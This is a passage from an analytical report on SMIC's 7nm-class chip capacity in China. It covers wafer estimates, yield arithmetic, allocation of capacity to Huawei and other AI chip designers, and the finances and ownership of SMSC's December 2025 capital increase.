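| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | All of SMIC, 7nm and below | 45,000 by end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | All of China, 7nm or 5nm level | under 20,000, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years |

Nikkei Asia does not give a period for its wafer figures, but Gerstl, in *Chinese Chip Companies Plan Significant Expansion of Modern Production Technologies*, reads them as monthly, the usual period in the industry.

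Oddly, the estimate for SMIC alone is more than twice the one for the whole country. This may be partly because Patel and colleagues estimate capacity, while Nikkei Asia mostly writes about output, and the gap between capacity and output was already wide at SMSC in 2020. Patel and colleagues call their number conservative, so they would presumably expect the true difference between the estimates to be even larger.

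SN1 alone could account for a capacity of fewer than 20,000 wafers a month. A capacity of 45,000 would be more than SMIC ever planned for SN1, so it would require a second plant in Shanghai, the lines in Beijing, or both.

The reported doubling does not settle the matter either. If SMIC started from 45,000, it would reach 90,000, more than Patel and colleagues expect even in 2027. If it started from under 20,000, it would reach less than 40,000, and other companies would have to supply at least 60,000 of the national goal.

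That goal looks very ambitious. In 2020 SMIC budgeted about $259,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity at SN1. At that price, adding 80,000 wafers a month would cost roughly $21 billion, and 7nm-class wafers need more machine time than the 14nm wafers SN1 was first built to make. One of Nikkei Asia's sources also mentioned a target of another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. At the same price, that would cost about $130 billion, and toolmakers might not be able to deliver the machines.

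### From wafers to working chips

The number of chips on a wafer depends on their size. A common approximation is

$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. A 12-inch wafer is 300 millimetres across, so it holds about 90 chips of 600 square millimetres or 640 chips of 100.

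If half the chips work, 10,000 wafers produce about 450,000 large chips or 3.2 million small ones. These chip areas and the yield are illustrative. The Kirin 9030 has a measured area of about 140 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 450 of them, and 10,000 wafers at the same assumed yield would supply 2.2 million phones.

Using the same yield for both sizes overstates the output of large chips. If defects fall at random and half of the 100-square-millimetre chips have none, a chip six times as large needs six such areas without a defect. The chance of that is 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6%, so the 10,000 wafers would give only about 14,000 large chips. The real drop is smaller, because defects tend to cluster and designers add spare circuits that can replace broken ones. Still, a good phone processor is weak evidence that a plant can make large AI chips at a tolerable cost.

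The main doubt about N+3 is its yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that SMIC makes a production-quality phone chip on N+3 but expects low yields to rule the process out for data-centre AI chips. A month earlier, Nikkei Asia had reported that Huawei's latest Ascend AI processors already use N+3. Both could be right, since a buyer with no foreign supplier may accept yields that a commercial customer would refuse.

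SMIC does not publish its yields, but Patel and colleagues call them poor for its 7nm-class processes, especially on large chips such as the Ascend. They also write that at most 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend chips a month. Assuming an Ascend chip measures around 600 square millimetres, that many wafers would hold only 1.8 million even if every chip worked, so they probably meant millions a year.

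### Who gets the wafers

Huawei's phone chips and Ascend AI processors compete for the same production lines. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC was giving Ascend a fairly small part of its capacity because small phone chips made better business sense.

Apart from Huawei, the companies seeking SMIC's 7nm capacity are mostly AI chip designers that once used TSMC or Samsung and can no longer count on them. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of this capacity a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. Price is one factor in who gets capacity. According to two of Nikkei Asia's sources, central and local governments also help determine how much each designer receives. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Sugon, then smaller firms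 such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity for Huawei's Ascend processors by the end of 2025, but that Huawei would run short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. They estimated that China's own memory makers would supply enough in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C processors. The reports from 2026 put more emphasis on SMIC's limited capacity. Memory may still limit Huawei, while chip designers with lower priority at SMIC cannot get enough wafers.

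Hua Hong may provide some relief. Heise reports that Reuters's sources expect its 7nm line to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, with the AI chip designer Biren as a likely customer. domain-b's *China’s No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance* describes the line as still in test production or early design, so it could reach that volume later.

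Hua Hong may be moving toward 7nm-class production with SMIC's help. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. If so, SMIC is giving its nearest rival its main technical advantage within China. Huawei is a potential rival as well as a customer. The Financial Times report relayed by TrendForce described three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, one due to start by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. At full production, the three together could make more than SMIC's comparable lines did in August 2025. SMSC's share of China's 7nm-class chips could then shrink even if it expands quickly.

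## The 2025 capital increase and SMSC's finances

On 29 December 2025, two of SMSC's shareholders and three new investors agreed to pay $7.778 billion into the company, more than the $6.5 billion it had previously raised. SMIC published the terms the next day, along with SMSC's profits for 2023 and 2024. SMIC had warned in 2020 that SMSC might make large losses, but SMSC made a profit of about $520 million in 2023.

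### Who pays and who owns what

| Shareholder | New cash | Stake before | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC Holdings | $3,663m | 38.515% | 41.561% |
| Big Fund, first phase | none | 14.562% | 9.392% |
| Big Fund, second phase | none | 23.077% | 14.885% |
| Big Fund, third phase | $1,832m | none | 8.361% |
| Shanghai IC Fund, first phase | none | 12.308% | 7.939% |
| Shanghai IC Fund, second phase | $835m | 11.538% | 11.253% |
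| Taixin Dingji | $1,215m | none | 5.545% |
| Xiandao IC fund | $233m | none | 1.063% |
| Total | $7,778m | 100% | 100% |

SMIC Holdings held 38.5% of SMSC but is supplying 47% of the money, so its stake is rising, whereas in 2020 it let its stake fall. The Big Fund's combined stake drops from 37.6% to 32.6% because its first two phases are paying nothing. The stake of Shanghai's funds and companies rises from 23.8% to 25.8%. SMIC's lead over the Big Fund grows from less than one percentage point to almost nine.

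The Big Fund's three phases together will have an economic interest of about 37% in SMSC, including indirect interests and based on the shareholdings that SMIC reported for June 2026. The first phase alone had the same interest in 2018.

Two of the new investors belong to Shanghai. The city's state-asset regulator, which holds the city's shares in companies, owns all of Taixin Dingji, a management and consulting company founded in August 2024. The other investor, the Xiandao IC fund, was founded a month earlier. The city's finance bureau owns about 44% of the fund, companies under the city's regulator own 30%, and the Pudong district's state-asset regulator owns 22%.

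SMIC Holdings is paying less than half of the $7.778 billion, and outside investors are paying the remaining $4.115 billion. Some press reports wrongly said that SMIC was investing the whole amount. Only the outside money is new to SMIC as a group, since SMIC Holdings' payment moves cash from one SMIC company to another. China's big state banks did not sign the deal, although other reports listed them among the parties. Their shares in the Big Fund's third phase give them an indirect interest of about 2.6% in SMSC.

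### How SMIC controls SMSC with 41.6%

SMIC still nominates four of SMSC's seven directors and the chairman, and still manages daily operations alone. The first and second phases of the Big Fund and the second phase of the Shanghai IC Fund nominate one director each.

The new investors get little say in how SMSC is run. The Big Fund's third phase and Taixin Dingji are together paying about $3 billion, and each may nominate one of the six members of the supervisory board, which oversees the directors but does not manage the company. The Xiandao fund has no seat on the board of directors or the supervisory board.

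SMSC's shareholders' meeting formally elects the directors, and the outside shareholders will hold 58.4% of the capital. SMIC does not explain what would happen if they rejected one of its nominees. It treats its board majority as secure, presumably because the partners have agreed to support each other's candidates. A dispute over seats seems unlikely, since SMIC's own largest shareholders are state-backed too. In June 2026, China Information and Communication Technology, a state-owned telecoms group, held 13.5% of SMIC, and the first phase of the Big Fund held 6.8%.

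SMIC's shareholders voted on the 2018 and 2020 rounds but not on this one. Hong Kong's rules let the board approve a deal by itself if the other parties are connected to the listed company only through a subsidiary. The Big Fund's first phase owned 15% of SMIC at the time of the first round but less than 5% by the end of 2025. SMIC director Huang Dengshan, who is a vice-president of all three phases of the fund, abstained from the board vote.

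The exemption also meant SMIC did not have to hire an independent adviser or send shareholders a circular, so the largest round lacks detailed documents like those that accompanied the first two.

### The price

Of the $7.778 billion, $3.577 billion counts as registered capital. The other $4.201 billion goes into SMSC's capital reserve, an account for what shareholders pay above the registered capital. The price is therefore $2.17 per $1 of registered capital. At that price, SMSC was worth $14.1 billion before the new money and will be worth $21.9 billion once all of it is paid in.

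SMSC had net assets of RMB 57.462 billion on 30 September 2025, or about $8.1 billion at 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

| Round | Price per $1 of registered capital | Net assets per $1 of registered capital | Price as a multiple of net assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | $1.00 | $0.97 | 1.04 |
| May 2020 | $1.00 | $0.97 | 1.03 |
| December 2025 | $2.17 | $1.24 | 1.75 |

SMIC says the parties negotiated the price based on SMSC's net assets, taking into account its industry and business. SMIC published no valuation, but the price can be compared with two others. In June 2026 SMIC completed its purchase of the 49% of SMNC, the Beijing venture, held by outside investors. It paid with new shares worth $5.96 billion, about twice the stake's book value of $2.99 billion. SMIC's own Hong Kong shares closed at HK$50.70 just before 1 April 2026, about 2.4 times its net assets per share at the end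 of 2025.

A lower multiple for SMSC makes sense because its shares have no public market and, under the terms SMIC described in 2020, it cannot pay a dividend without the consent of directors from both sides. The price looks moderate, but it is only a rough guide to what a private buyer would pay, since state-backed investors were on both sides of the negotiation.

The shareholders that are paying nothing also gain, because the capital reserve belongs to all shareholders in proportion to their stakes. The net assets behind each $1 of their registered capital will rise from $1.24 to about $1.57. On paper, a fund that bought in at the end of 2020 has earned about 17% a year.

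SMIC bears some of the cost of this because it is buying more than its proportionate share at a price above book value. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) shows a $97 million deduction from the company's own shareholders' equity for diluted interests in subsidiaries. The first SMSC instalment alone should have reduced that equity by about $94 million.

### Where the profits come from

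SMSC made a net profit of RMB 3.666 billion in 2023 and RMB 3.932 billion in 2024, or about $520 million and $550 million. The 2024 profit was equal to three quarters of the SMIC group's $730 million profit that year. Based on ownership stakes at the time, about $210 million of SMSC's 2024 profit belonged to SMIC's shareholders and $340 million to SMSC's outside investors.

SMIC publishes SMSC's accounts only in combination with those of four other large subsidiaries that have outside shareholders, including SMNC. The five companies together made a profit of $290 million in 2024, less than SMSC made alone, so the other four must have lost about $260 million. The exact loss is uncertain because SMSC's profit follows Chinese accounting standards and the combined accounts follow international ones, but the gap between the two profits is far too large for the different standards to explain.

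SMSC was probably also profitable in most of the other years since 2020. Its net assets grew from $6.14 billion at the end of 2020 to about $8.1 billion in September 2025, without any new capital. The profits of 2023 and 2024 account for a little over half of the increase.

The missing accounts would show SMSC's sales, government grants and depreciation. The group's accounts set some limits on what those figures could be.

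The whole SMIC group recorded $402 million of government funding as income in 2024. Even if SMSC had received all of it, which is very unlikely, SMSC would still have made a profit of about $150 million without it, so subsidies of this kind cannot explain all of SMSC's profit.

SMSC's profits were the same before and after tax in both years, so it recorded no income tax. At the standard rate of 25%, it would have owed about $138 million for 2024. Tax holidays and other concessions saved the group $143 million that year, and SMSC could account for nearly all of that. It might instead have offset its profit with losses from its early years.

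SMSC installed its first production machines in 2019 and 2020, so depreciation on any that SMIC writes off over five years would have stopped adding to SMSC's costs in 2024 or 2025. That may help SMSC's later profits, but it came too late to explain its 2023 result.

SMSC's accounts may overstate how profitable advanced chips are for SMIC as a whole, because other SMIC companies may have paid to develop N+2 and N+3. SMIC has a wholly owned research subsidiary, and the group spent $765 million on research and development in 2024. SMIC can also influence SMSC's profit through the prices its companies charge each other.

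The simplest explanation is that SMSC charges high prices to customers who have nowhere else to go. Low yields wouldn't necessarily prevent this. SMIC reports its sales by the wafer, and a customer that pays by the wafer bears most of the cost of defective chips.

Those customers are harder to identify. SMIC's largest customer provided 8.0% of its revenue in 2025, or about $746 million. That is not much revenue for a plant that earned $550 million in profit in 2024, so if the customer is Huawei, and SMIC counts all of Huawei's purchases together, SMSC must have other large buyers. But Huawei may buy through companies that SMIC counts separately.

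None of the five subsidiaries paid a dividend to its outside shareholders in 2024 or 2025. SMSC has kept its profits, and its owners are putting in more capital.

### What the money is for

SMIC's only stated purpose for the capital increase is to lower SMSC's debts relative to its assets and strengthen the group's finances. Analysts expect SMSC to spend the money on advanced capacity, as in Trivium China's note *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity*.

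New equity lowers a company's debt ratio as soon as it arrives, however the money is later used, so SMIC's explanation is true but not very informative. SMIC does not publish SMSC's debts, but the combined liabilities of the five subsidiaries were 35% of their assets at the end of 2024 and 27% a year later. Neither figure suggests an urgent problem, though SMSC's own ratio may have been higher.

The size of the capital increase suggests that the money is for expansion. At the end of 2024 the five subsidiaries together owed $12.0 billion, including unpaid bills, and SMSC would need $7.778 billion to repay debt only if it owed about two thirds of that. Once the round is complete, shareholders will have paid in $14.3 billion since SMSC's founding. That is more than 1.5 times the $9.06 billion, including loans, that SMIC budgeted for all of SN1 in 2020. Either the plant has become much more expensive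 or SMSC is paying for more capacity than the original 35,000 wafers a month.

SMIC says that two days after the agreements, the group had commitments to buy $10.7 billion worth of machines, but it does not say which plants they were for. At SN1's budgeted cost per wafer of capacity, $7.778 billion would pay for about 30,000 more wafers a month at 14nm, and fewer at 7nm-class nodes.

The two purposes complement each other, since a company with less debt can borrow more for its next machines. But SMIC named no process, capacity target or project budget in the announcement, so outsiders cannot check whether SMSC spent the money as planned.

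### What the investors have paid

Each investor had to pay 40% of its contribution by 31 December 2025, two days after signing, and has until 31 December 2026 to pay the rest. SMSC can call for the remaining 60% in stages.

All the investors appear to have paid the first part on time. SMIC puts its share of SMSC at the end of 2025 at 40.06%, between the old stake and the new one. That is the share it would have if every investor had paid exactly 40% (amounts in millions of dollars of registered capital):

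$$\frac{2{,}503.5 + 0.4 \times 1{,}684.7}{6{,}500 + 0.4 \times 3{,}577.3} \approx 40.06\%$$

One figure in the same annual results conflicts with this. SMIC reports that the second phase of the Shanghai IC Fund contributed $835 million, its full commitment, to a subsidiary during 2025. This is probably the amount the fund promised rather than the amount it paid that year, because it made a further payment in 2026.

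SMIC reports that outside shareholders paid $1,792.7 million into its subsidiaries in the first half of 2026. Of this, $558.2 million came from the second phase of the Big Fund, which is not contributing to the SMSC round. The remaining $1,234.5 million is exactly 30% of what the outside investors owe SMSC. It includes $250.5 million from the second phase of the Shanghai IC Fund, which is exactly 30% of that fund's commitment. SMIC does not name the recipient of the $1,234.5 million, but the two exact matches suggest that it was probably SMSC.

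The outside investors had therefore probably paid 70% by 30 June 2026. SMIC Holdings' payments do not appear in the group accounts, because they cancel out within the group. If SMIC Holdings kept pace with the others, SMSC had received about $5.44 billion by then. The remaining $2.33 billion, including $1.10 billion from SMIC Holdings, is due by the end of December 2026.
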